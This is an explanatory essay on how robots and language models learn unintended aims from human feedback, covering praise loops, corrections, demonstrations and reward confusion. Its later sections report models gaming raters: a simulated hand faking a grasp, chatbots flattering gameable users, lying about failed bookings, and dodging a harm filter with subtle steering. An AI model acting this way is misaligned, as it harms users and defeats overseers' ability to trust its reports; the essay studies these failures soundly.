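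People may also praise or scold the same action depending on how it compares with the learner's past behaviour. In another experiment with virtual dogs, MacGlashan and colleagues told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at a task. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds, and in the third round every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

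Trainers also tend to say less as a learner improves. A person may stop praising because everything is going well, but software that records silence as 0 will lower its estimate of a good action. Suppose the estimate starts at 1 and moves a quarter of the way towards each new reward. After three silent rounds it has dropped to 0.42, and the robot switches to a worse action with an estimate of 0.5.

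Cobot, a software agent that Isbell and colleagues described in 2001, learned how to behave in an online chat room from the rewards and punishments of many users. MacGlashan and colleagues count it as a partial success for treating human feedback as reward, but add that Isbell's team reported problems as feedback diminished. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) cites Cobot in support of a stronger claim, that machines trained in this way often unlearn what they knew or pick up unintended behaviour that their trainers fail to notice. When there are many users, nobody sees all the feedback, so the combined feedback may reward something that none of them wanted, even if each person finds their own reactions reasonable.

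*Social is special* contrasts treating praise as reward with how people learn from one another. In its example, a mentor praises Allen for writing short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing that way because he has come to like it. A learner that only maximised the mentor's praise would have no reason to continue.

### Remedies and their costs

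The simplest remedy is to make the learner short-sighted. TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, learns to predict the trainer's feedback and chooses the action it predicts will get the best immediate feedback. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, which assumes that the trainer has already taken the future into account. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) used TAMER on a physical robot in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*.

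A short horizon stops the robot from stepping back merely to earn praise for stepping forward, but it prevents praise at the end of a task from teaching the robot how to get there. Even with γ at 0.62, the threshold in the cup example, a reward ten steps away keeps less than 1% of its value, so the trainer has to comment on many individual steps. Citing later work by Knox and Stone, Ho and colleagues add that short-sighted learning prevents the robot from generalising usefully to future actions. A short horizon also does not fully protect against the trainers who praised every step on the path, since a backward step then earns as much as a forward one.

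TAMER has a further weakness, because it treats the size of the praise as a value to be predicted. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball. They gave it many rapid rewards, which added up to a large total. Then they taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but rewarding it once for this made it move forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the predicted value of staying still below that of moving.

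Their alternative is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. COACH treats feedback as a comment on whether an action was better or worse than what the robot usually does. The technical name for this difference is the *advantage*:

advantage of an action = value of taking that action − average value of the robot's current behaviour

Praise makes the action more likely and a scolding makes it less likely. If the trainer says nothing, the policy does not change.

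Suppose the cup robot already goes straight to the table and receives a reward of 1 only for finishing the job. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, stepping back delays the finish by two steps and reduces its value to 0.81, so the advantage of stepping back is −0.19. Stepping forward again has an advantage of 0 because the robot normally does that. If a trainer's feedback matched these advantages, the robot would gain nothing by going back and forth.

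MacGlashan and colleagues taught the TurtleBot five behaviours with COACH, including following the ball and moving back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. Each took less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, so the experiment was more a demonstration than a test of ordinary users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw images in Minecraft.

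The method works as intended only if people's feedback resembles the advantage. The experiment with bad, alright and good dogs gives partial evidence that it does. People did respond to improvement, but a dog that stayed alright received −18.3 when it should have received about 0.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy if the trainer gives either of two other kinds of feedback, an ordinary reward for each step or a mark of right (1) or wrong (0) for each action. This happens because COACH ignores the discount factor and so behaves as if γ were 1. The paper's variant, E-COACH, gives less weight to later feedback and provably converges for all three kinds.

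However, their proof for right-or-wrong marks assumes that the marks never stop. Under that assumption, a robot that always acts correctly earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and it loses one of those terms for each wrong action. The owner of the cup robot stops giving feedback once the cup is on the table. Finishing then earns a single 1, so the robot again earns more by repeating the loop.

Another remedy is to turn the job into a *continuing task*, one that has no final step after which feedback ends. If the owner keeps rewarding the robot with 1 per step for leaving the cup on the table, or for doing its next job correctly, finishing is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, well above the 4.74 for looping. However, a person or an automatic signal has to keep supplying the reward. The remedy also fails if the trainer praises backward steps, because looping then earns 10 too. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning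 Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, found that people's mostly positive feedback caused problems even in continuing tasks when the learner concentrated its updates on situations near its current one.

The two successful programs in the virtual-dog experiments went furthest in treating feedback as communication. Each started with a set of policies the trainer might have in mind and raised the probability of those that fitted the feedback. One started with 2,592 policies for a garden of nine tiles. A household robot would have far more possibilities to cover, so it would need strong assumptions about what people are likely to want. Such a program also looks for the behaviour the trainer has in mind, so it would not by itself find a better way of doing the job.

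### Robots taught by people in 2025 and 2026

A new robot can still learn to undo and repeat steps for praise instead of finishing its job if four conditions hold. Its software adds up praise over later steps, its feedback stops when the job is done, it can put off finishing, and the penalty for undoing a step is smaller than the praise it can then earn again. Better cameras and larger neural networks do not change any of these conditions. A robot that decides for itself when a room is tidy has much more opportunity to fall into this loop than a robot tutor whose story ends at the last page whatever it does.

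Some methods, including those in the 2025 survey of interactive imitation learning, ask people to compare two performances instead of praising single steps. A person who sees one robot put the cup down and another shuffle about in front of the table will prefer the first, so comparisons can penalize the loop directly, but only if someone has seen a loop. If a reward model has learned only that being near the table is good, and gives points for every moment spent there, a policy trained to maximize the total could again earn more by not finishing. Corrections by touch avoid the running total of praise but can teach a wrong aim in other ways, and users' ratings of chatbots have other problems.

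The documented failures come from virtual animals, a chat room and laboratory robots. They are good evidence that the mechanism is real, but we can't use them to estimate how many robots now in homes and schools are exposed to it. A maker can check its own robot by comparing the total reward for runs that finish the job with the total for runs that repeatedly come close without finishing. If the unfinished runs earn more, further training on the same feedback is likely to make the problem worse.

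## When corrections and examples teach the wrong aim

A robot that learns from pushes on its arm rather than from praise can still learn the wrong aim. A person who moves the arm, or shows the robot how to do a job, changes many things at once but usually intends only one or two of those changes. The robot has to infer which ones were intended, and it can get this wrong even when the teacher is sincere and competent.

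### What a push changes

A robot arm that people can touch usually treats a push as a disturbance. It gives way, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) instead treat a push as evidence of what the person wants, which they model as a weighted sum of features of the movement. They also subtract a penalty for the effort of pushing, so a robot that maximises the total gains nothing by provoking corrections.

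In a simplified form, the robot adjusts each weight after a push by

new weight = old weight + step size × (feature on the corrected path − feature on the planned path)

Suppose the robot carries its owner's coffee too high above the table. Its two features, lowness and closeness to the owner, both range from 0 to 1, and both weights start at 0. From her chair, she pulls the arm down, which increases lowness by 0.30 and incidentally increases closeness by 0.10. With a step size of 1, the weights on lowness and closeness become 0.30 and 0.10. The robot now prefers paths that are lower and closer to her, although she only wanted a lower path.

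Even a weight of 0.10 on closeness to the owner determines which path the robot takes when the paths are otherwise equal. If two paths are equally low the next day and one passes 0.5 nearer to her, that path scores 0.05 higher, and the robot carries hot coffee past her shoulder. More teaching may not help. Side effects of corrections tend to cancel out when they go in random directions, but an owner who always sits on the same side of the table pulls the arm towards herself each time. Five such corrections would raise the weight to 0.50.

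Losey and colleagues have the robot learn an objective instead of a single corrected path because an objective carries over to new situations. If someone corrects the arm to move closer to one table, the arm will also move closer to a second table. An accidental preference carries over in the same way, so the coffee robot would also pass close to guests.

Their remedy is to update only the feature the person was most likely trying to correct. In the example, lowness changed most, so its weight rises to 0.30 and the weight on closeness stays at 0.

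Losey and colleagues ran two user studies with a seven-jointed JACO2 arm. The robot started each task with a wrong objective, and participants had to intervene while it was moving. In the first study, participants taught it the task and preferred robots that learned from their pushes to robots that did not. The second study compared updating every feature with updating only one, and Losey and colleagues report that updating only one reduced unintended learning. In simulations, their fast method did about as well as a much fuller calculation, which suggests that the main weakness is people's imprecise pushes rather than the robot's shortcuts.

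The one-feature rule fails when an accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the owner moves the arm 0.10 away from a vase and it happens to sink by 0.30, the robot learns to keep the arm low and ignores the vase. The rule also depends on how the designers scaled the features. If the unit for distance from the vase were a quarter as large, the same movement away from it would count as 0.40, and the robot would correctly learn to keep the arm away from the vase.

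Someone who wants to change two things about a robot arm's motion has to push it at least twice, and the pushes may make sense only together. The first may leave the arm in a slightly worse place, which the person accepts because it makes the second possible. Li and Canberk (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, built this trade-off into the robot's model of the person. In remote and in-person experiments, users conveyed their objective better when the robot considered the sequence of pushes than when it treated each push separately or waited for the final path.

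### Wants the robot has no feature for

All of these methods assume that the robot has a feature for what the person cares about. Suppose the owner pulls the arm sideways because it is passing over her laptop, but the robot has features only for height and distance from people. No setting of its weights can represent her reason. The update formula still produces a number for each feature, so the robot changes the weight it gives to height or to distance from people.

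According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Bobu and colleagues recognised in 2020 that people often try to convey features missing from the robot's model. They proposed that the robot estimate how well the features it does have explain a correction. A poor fit is a reason to leave the robot's weights unchanged, but it doesn't show what the person wanted.

A later method from some of the same researchers, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, lets people teach the missing feature. The person moves the arm several times from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. A neural network then learns a quantity that falls along each of these movements. This works if the laptop stands alone. If a cup stands next to it, every movement away from the laptop is also away from the cup, and the robot cannot tell which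 object matters.

*Environment Edits* addresses this ambiguity by having the person correct the scene. The robot's motion replays unchanged in a virtual room, and the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. If she drags the laptop out of the way and leaves the cup, only the laptop's position can explain the edit.

The researchers tested this with a laptop that the robot arm should avoid and a nearby cup that the arm could ignore. When they corrected the robot's path, every model they trained learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood, rather than the laptop specifically. When they edited the scene instead, one model, which was given a hand-built description of where each object was relative to the gripper, learned something close to the right preference. Two models that had to work out such relations themselves avoided too wide an area, and the older feature-learning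 method could not link the preference to the laptop at all.

So the new kind of correction helps only if the model can represent what the correction isolates. It also can't replace pushing, because moving furniture can't show the robot how fast the arm should go. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and left studying how ordinary people choose between the two kinds for future work. Their tests also didn't include the problem of an owner who moves a cup because she wants to drink from it rather than to correct the robot.

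### Demonstrations that fit several aims

Showing the robot the whole job gives it more information than a push does, but even flawless examples can fit more than one aim. Shah and colleagues give the example of a program that books flights for a user called Alice after seeing two of her past choices. Her true weights are −5 per stop, −3 for a night flight and −1 per unit of price, so she dislikes all three. The program finds weights of −5, +2 and +1, which also reproduce both of her choices. The table shows the first of her two choices, then two invented flights that she might be offered later.

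| Flight | Price | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice chose this | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Alice rejected this | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Alice rejected this | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Later offer | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| Later offer | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Alice took the only non-stop flight in both of her recorded choices, so they provide a lot of evidence about her preference on stops and very little about her preferences on price or night flights. The program therefore books her an expensive night flight when a cheap daytime one is available, even though it made no arithmetical error and she gave it no bad example.

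Robots that learn from demonstrations face a further difficulty, because people don't attend equally to everything they care about. Someone guiding an arm with a full mug may concentrate on keeping it upright and pass the laptop at varying distances. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, show why the robot cannot tell whether she is indifferent to the laptop or merely busy with the mug. In their model, the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

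exp(sum over features of attention × weight × feature value)

Attention and weight affect the demonstrations only through their product. A person who cares a great deal about the laptop (weight 2) but gives it little attention (0.1) produces the same demonstrations as one who cares little (weight 0.2) and gives it full attention (1). More demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish the two people.

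Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, after a language model has removed those unlikely to matter for the task. It then names one in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, when the teacher had neglected one feature, this method recovered the intended objective better than asking about features at random. When the teacher had neglected two, the size of the advantage depended on which two.

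Merker and colleagues also had 12 people guide a real Franka arm carrying a mug. The participants knew all four aims from the start, which were to keep the mug upright, stay low, and avoid the laptop and people. In one condition the robot only asked for more demonstrations, in another it first performed its current best attempt, and in the third it named the neglected feature. The researchers made sure it always named the right feature, so the study tested the request, not the robot's ability to identify what had been neglected.

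The learned objective improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named a feature, but got worse by 0.018 after the plain request and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt. But the software also weighted the demonstrations differently in the named-feature condition, treating the new ones as evidence mainly about that feature and the old ones as evidence about the others. Without this weighting, the objective in that condition got worse by 0.017, about as much as in the other two. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were not statistically significant.

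The explanation, then, mainly justifies the weighting, because it gives the robot reason to assume that people attended to the feature it had just named. Participants' own accounts support that assumption. After hearing the feature named, they overwhelmingly said that they had emphasised it. When they watched the robot's attempt instead, they often misidentified the problem, even though they knew all four aims. The explanation did not measurably reduce their workload, and only five of the 12 liked this version best, as many as preferred watching the attempt.

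People had trouble diagnosing the robot from its movements, so owners may not catch wrong lessons by themselves. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and found that teachers judge learning mainly from visible behaviour. In some of the studies, people adapted their teaching in response to the robot's gaze and scripted reactions, even though it learned nothing during the lesson. When the owner of the coffee robot sees the arm move lower after her push, she would reasonably conclude that it has understood her.

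### Comparisons and the wrong cause

A reward model trained on people's choices between two performances can also learn the wrong thing. *Causal confusion* is a model's reliance on something that merely accompanies what matters. Shah and colleagues cite a program for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it happens in a model that is learning a reward.

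People might compare video clips of a robot handing someone a cup and always prefer the clip in which it moves gently. Gentle movements are slow, so the arm spends four seconds near the person in the preferred clips and two in the others. A reward model could predict every choice by awarding one point per second spent near the person. A policy trained on that reward would learn to hold the cup near the person without handing it over, because a minute of hovering scores 60 points, while the preferred clips score only four.

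Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this kind of failure systematically. They found that irrelevant features, errors in people's stated preferences and incomplete observations can each make it worse. In the cup example, if the reward model's input left out the arm's speed, the model would have to rely on the time spent near the person. Tien and colleagues also observed that training a policy on the mistaken reward drives it into situations the comparisons never covered, where the predicted reward is high and the true reward is low, as happens with the hovering robot.

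Both goal misgeneralization and specification gaming occur here, at different stages. The people's choices were correct and the reward model learned a wrong rule from them, after which the policy earned a high reward from a flawed signal. The repair has to start with the reward model, for example by asking people to compare clips that include hovering. (These raters saw exactly what the robot did. A robot that misleads its raters creates a different problem.)

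### The agent that followed the wrong guide

An experiment in simulated 3D worlds shows how an agent can learn a wrong aim from almost perfect examples. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent that could learn a new route by watching somebody else. Each world had bumpy ground, obstacles and several coloured spheres, which the agent had to visit repeatedly in a hidden order. The order varied between worlds, and the exact reverse order also counted as correct.

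The agent always earned a point for the first sphere it visited. After that, it gained 1 point for each correct sphere, lost 1 for each wrong one, and got 0 for returning to the sphere it had just left. With five spheres, a randomly chosen circuit has only a one in twelve chance of being correct, so the agent could score better by watching someone who knew the correct order.

The agent followed a scripted guide but got no reward for doing so, since all its points came from its own visits. A separate part of the training made the agent predict where the guide was, so that it would not overlook the guide. The guide also vanished and reappeared at random during a session, a technique called dropout. To earn more than a little while the guide was away, the agent had to remember the route and continue alone.

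After training, every full circuit the agent completed in 1,000 trials ran in the direction the guide had shown. The agent could also learn a route from a recorded human player and keep following it after the player had gone. Its network no longer changed at that stage, so it held each new route only in its short-term memory.

Shah and colleagues then paired the trained agent with three kinds of guide: an expert, one that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds in worlds 32 metres square, with obstacles and five spheres, and the guide now stayed for the whole session. With the anti-expert, the agent kept following it and scored far lower than a policy of random actions.

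The scoring rule allows a skilled agent to score worse than an unskilled one. An agent that stands still or moves at random usually ends up with 0 or 1. One that skilfully follows an anti-expert to, say, 20 spheres earns 1 point for the first and loses 19 on the rest, for a total of −18. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice that something was wrong.

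Bhoopchand and colleagues had already noticed this weakness in their agent. When its guide began correctly and then started making mistakes, the agent copied the mistakes. When the guide demonstrated a wrong route and disappeared, the agent kept repeating that route by itself. This did not surprise the researchers, because the agent had trained only with near-perfect guides, so copying the guide had earned almost the same rewards as visiting the spheres in the right order.

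### Whether following was a goal or a habit

This counts as an unintended goal under the definition used here. The agent could not have been repeating a fixed sequence of movements, because it found its way around unfamiliar obstacles and consistently reproduced the order the guide had shown, whether or not the guide was still there.

The agent kept following the guide's route even when it lost a point for each visit. A psychologist might object that this looks like a habit, since habits persist after their outcome loses its value. But that assumes the behaviour was aimed at points. If the aim was to copy the guide's route faithfully, the outcome had kept its value. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a neuron whose activity rose while the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of the reward it received there. That fits an agent that pays more attention to spheres than to points, but other parts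 of the network may well have tracked the points, so the finding doesn't settle the matter.

The experiment also does not establish flexible pursuit. The agent does reach the same outcome by another means when it carries on from memory after the guide disappears, but dropout had trained it to do that. It is unclear whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or only a path across the ground. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the guide vanishes. An agent that then visited them in the demonstrated order would have found a new path to the same outcome, whereas one that walked to the old positions would have learned only a path.

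A better objection to calling this goal misgeneralization is that the agent may not have been able to do what its designers intended. Shah and colleagues require that the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. Here that means noticing the lost points, abandoning the guide and discovering the order by trial and error. Yet Bhoopchand and colleagues report that their agent could not solve the task without a guide. In an earlier experiment in a small, flat world, an agent did eventually learn to work out the order alone. For the final agent, Bhoopchand and colleagues kept making the worlds harder so that following a guide remained worthwhile. Shah and colleagues did not test whether a little extra training would have restored the ability to explore. Still, the agent could have stopped walking into spheres, which would have been enough to end its losses.

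### Whether varied guides would help

Both teams propose training with a wider range of guides, including some that are unreliable and some that have their own aims. The agent might then learn whom to follow and when to explore alone. Neither team tested this on the spheres.

Results from simpler games are encouraging. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Their shield-collecting agent behaved almost as intended once its training games were long enough to include stretches without monsters.

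Guides are harder to vary than coins. Suppose 5% of them are always wrong. Ignoring the free first point, an agent that follows every guide earns an average of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 points per sphere. One that stands still whenever the guide is bad earns 0.95, so training gives only a small reward for telling good guides from bad. A larger share of bad guides would increase that reward, but it would also make following less useful early on, before the agent has learned to follow. And if the bad guides in training are always wrong, the agent might still trust one who is right for the first ten minutes and wrong afterward.

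A household robot trained only by competent demonstrators would have the same gap in its experience. Nothing in its training would distinguish doing a job properly from doing what the nearest person shows it. The difference would appear when a toddler, or a visitor with bad intentions, gave the demonstration.

### Needless questions and felled trees

Examples can mislead a system even if nobody trains it on them. Gopher, the language model that generated a question about the value of a 6, was not trained on the ten worked sums, which were only in its prompt. The prompt also correctly instructed it to ask for any unknown values and give the answer once all were known. Gopher generated the right number of questions for sums with one or three unknowns, although every example had two. It went wrong only when there were no unknowns. So it had picked up much of the intended rule, but when the instruction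 conflicted with the pattern common to all ten examples, it followed the pattern.

A robot that reads stored examples of past conversations before it speaks could go wrong in the same way, even if its policy does not change. An obvious remedy would be to add an example in which it should answer immediately, but Shah and colleagues did not report trying this.

In their tree-cutting experiment, the agent's own progress led to a situation its experience had not prepared it for. The agent lived on a grid of 100 squares with ten trees and earned a point for each tree it cut down. New trees grew faster when more trees were standing. By the researchers' formula, the chance of a new tree at each step was about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best long-run policy was therefore to cut down fewer trees when they were scarce.

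The agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase. At first it was so clumsy that trees were always plentiful, and getting faster always brought more reward. Its learning could be described equally well as learning to fell trees sustainably or learning to fell them as fast as possible. Then it became good enough to clear the grid. In most of the 256 parallel copies of the world, the trees disappeared, followed by a long period of almost no reward. Eventually the agent learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained, and the forest recovered.

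The agent had no experience of scarcity until it caused some, so its mistake could be called ordinary incomplete learning. Its later correction depended on the one-in-a-million chance of regrowth. When Shah and colleagues set that chance to zero, the agent still felled every tree, and none grew back. A robot that learns at home could do similar lasting damage to its own supply of feedback, for instance by interrupting its owner so often that she stops correcting it.

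## When the robot can influence the people who rate it

In the failures described so far, people reacted honestly to what the robot did, and the software learned the wrong thing from their reactions. A robot that talks to the people who rate it, or controls what they see, can also fail by changing those reactions. People's approval depends on their mood, their beliefs and what they see happen. If the robot's actions affect any of these, training favours the actions that raise approval, even if they don't improve its work.

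*Gameable feedback* is feedback that a robot can improve by misleading or pressuring the person who gives it. When some of the robot's varied behaviour happens to mislead people into rating that behaviour more highly, training makes it more frequent. This can happen even if the robot has no plan to deceive anyone and no representation of the rater.

### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes work with the AI company DeepMind on training agents from comparisons. A person repeatedly chose between two short video clips, and a reward model trained on these choices supplied the agent's reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

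Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The raters were honest about what they saw, but *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), notes that the raters saw the scene from a single viewpoint and that the robot never learned the fine motor skills a real grasp requires. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

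DeepMind (2017) said in its post about the method that a person can spot and correct undesired behaviour while reviewing only about 0.1% of what the agent does. That is true when the behaviour looks wrong, but the false grasp looked right, so more comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced it. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar problem in the home, where a robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter hides things in the wrong cabinets.

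The false grasp was specification gaming. A tester could check whether it was also flexible pursuit by moving the camera and letting the robot see the camera's new position. If the hand shifted to block the new line of sight, the robot would be pursuing the appearance of a grasp. Otherwise, it would have learned only a position that used to work.

### Flattering two users in a hundred

All the raters of the simulated hand saw it from the same angle, but a robot that talks can treat each person differently. Suppose that 98% of a robot's users give honest answers an average rating of 0.7 and flattery 0.3. The other 2% give honesty 0.2 and flattery 0.9. (These figures are invented.)

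| Policy | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.690 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.312 |
| Flatters only the 2% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.704 |

The tailored policy has the highest average, 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.704, so training to maximise ratings favours it. This is only 0.014 above the honest policy's average. A developer who watched the average would see a rise of about 2% and might reasonably take it for a small improvement in the product.

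Training can still push strongly towards the tailored policy. Suppose the developer keeps the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as examples to imitate. Conversations with flattered users are rated 0.9, higher than all the honest ones, so 2% of users could supply about a third of the examples.

The robot has to recognise these users. Flattering one of them gains 0.7, while flattering anyone else loses 0.4, so the robot gains on average from flattering a user once the probability that the user belongs to the 2% exceeds 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.7), or about 36%. To raise that probability from 2% to 36%, the robot needs a cue that is 28 times as common among these users as among the rest. A single remark will rarely be that informative, but months of stored conversations might be. If half of all users preferred flattery, the robot would need no cue, because the probability would already be above 36%.

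### Four tasks with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would find such policies in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then adjusted the model towards the first group and away from the second. They repeated this with new conversations from the adjusted model until ratings stopped rising.

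They used 128,000 different opening situations, spread over four kinds of task.

| Task | Why the feedback was gameable | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about a harmful urge, such as gambling | Users gave high ratings to support for the urge | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event | Users could not see that the booking tool had failed, and disliked hearing about errors | To claim success, talk the user out of the booking, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
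| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated later replies more highly | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Users liked agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well on these tasks, except for some of its advice on harmful actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked for reassurance about selling medicine from her workplace to pay for tickets, and the trained model called the plan clever.

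In the first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that the chatbot could game. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy task so that most users preferred sound advice. The chatbot's stored notes described these users as independent and the gameable users as gullible or dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while advising everyone else appropriately.

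The model could also learn to target users from cues unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable. In one, the notes differed only in whether a user liked red or blue things. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the notes about gullibility. In another, the conversations opened identically, and the model could tell users apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. The calculation above would lead us to expect mistakes like these when gameable users are common, because flattering the wrong person is a smaller loss than missing the right one.

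Training Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, produced the same kinds of harmful behaviour. A different method, which trained models only to imitate the best-rated conversations, gave similar results, although more slowly and less reliably. The problem therefore does not seem to depend on one model or one algorithm.

The models learned something broader than a set of fixed phrases. Their behavior carried over easily to kinds of situations that training had left out. For example, a model trained only to give advice on harmful actions consistently lied about bookings. This fits the definition of an unintended goal, but which goal the models learned is less clear, because high ratings, agreement and the user's immediate comfort went together in training. The models' written reasoning mostly presented the harmful advice as good for the user, which does not settle the question.

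### Safeguards that moved the problem

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

Next, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, review conversations and veto the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale and a version that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy task, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed.

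The booking task gave the most worrying result. The filter had access to the failed booking, and its instructions classed hiding an error from the user as deception. The model stopped falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded, but learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user will discover a false confirmation on reaching the airport without a ticket, but may never suspect that a remark about the weather was connected to a software error.

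This looks like flexible pursuit, because the model took another route when the filter blocked the first. However, it found the second route through further training. A finished model that got round a new obstacle without retraining would be stronger evidence. The distinction matters less for a robot that keeps learning at home. If a family scolds the robot for one form of pressure, they may gradually teach it another form that they do not notice.

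Developers also commonly penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that this discourages the model from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Training then maximises the average, over all conversations, of

reward − τ × (distance from the earlier model's replies)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model can tell users apart, it can make the best trade-off for each kind of user separately. The best policy multiplies the earlier odds of flattering a user by exp(extra reward for flattery ÷ τ).

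Suppose the earlier model flattered a gameable user 1% of the time, and flattery earns 0.7 more from this user, as in the invented example. With τ at 0.1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, and the model now flatters the user about 92% of the time. The share of gameable users does not enter the calculation, so the penalty does not protect them any better when they are a small minority. With τ at 0.5, flattery would rise only to about 4%, but the model would also learn much less from everyone's useful feedback.

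Standard tests did not reliably catch the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran one test of toxic language and two of *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear even when it is untrue or bad for them. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original model. When only 2% of users were gameable, the differences disappeared, and models given extra safety examples could look better than before while still doing harm. Testers see only the good behaviour if they never play a gameable user.

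Another language model could recognise openly harmful replies when shown conversations like those used in training, but it often missed subtle steering. Usually only the developer has such conversations, so an outside tester would struggle to run even this check.

### Simulated audiences and real people

The researchers chose tasks in which they expected trouble, such as one with a booking tool that always failed. No real person rated the chatbot. The researchers call it unrealistic that users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly. The conversations used for the main results had only one or two turns. These results show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it occurs in products.

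Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of real users who rate in this way would be enough. This is a persuasive argument that training can go wrong, since almost any large group of users will include some who reward bad advice. It is harder to say whether a developer's training would teach a chatbot to pick them out, because real users leave many conversations unrated, and the signs that a person can be gamed are less clear than a note in the chatbot's memory.

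*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests a less personal kind of influence, in which a model has to please an audience as a whole. El and Zou trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities compared two messages, and the model learned from the one that most of them preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict their comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as false claims about the product.

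Under the second method, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen, one of the two models. The paper reports this as a 188.6% increase, though it amounts to about three more posts in a hundred. In one sales pitch, a trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Nine of the ten combinations of model and problem got worse. The exception was disinformation in the other model's social media posts, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

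It is less clear that the dishonesty won over the audience. Under the first training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches containing false claims rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate against the original model rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The paper's abstract also pairs gains and harms from different training runs for sales and elections, so its detailed results are a better guide. They show that training for approval often makes models somewhat less honest, but they don't show that dishonesty caused each gain in approval.

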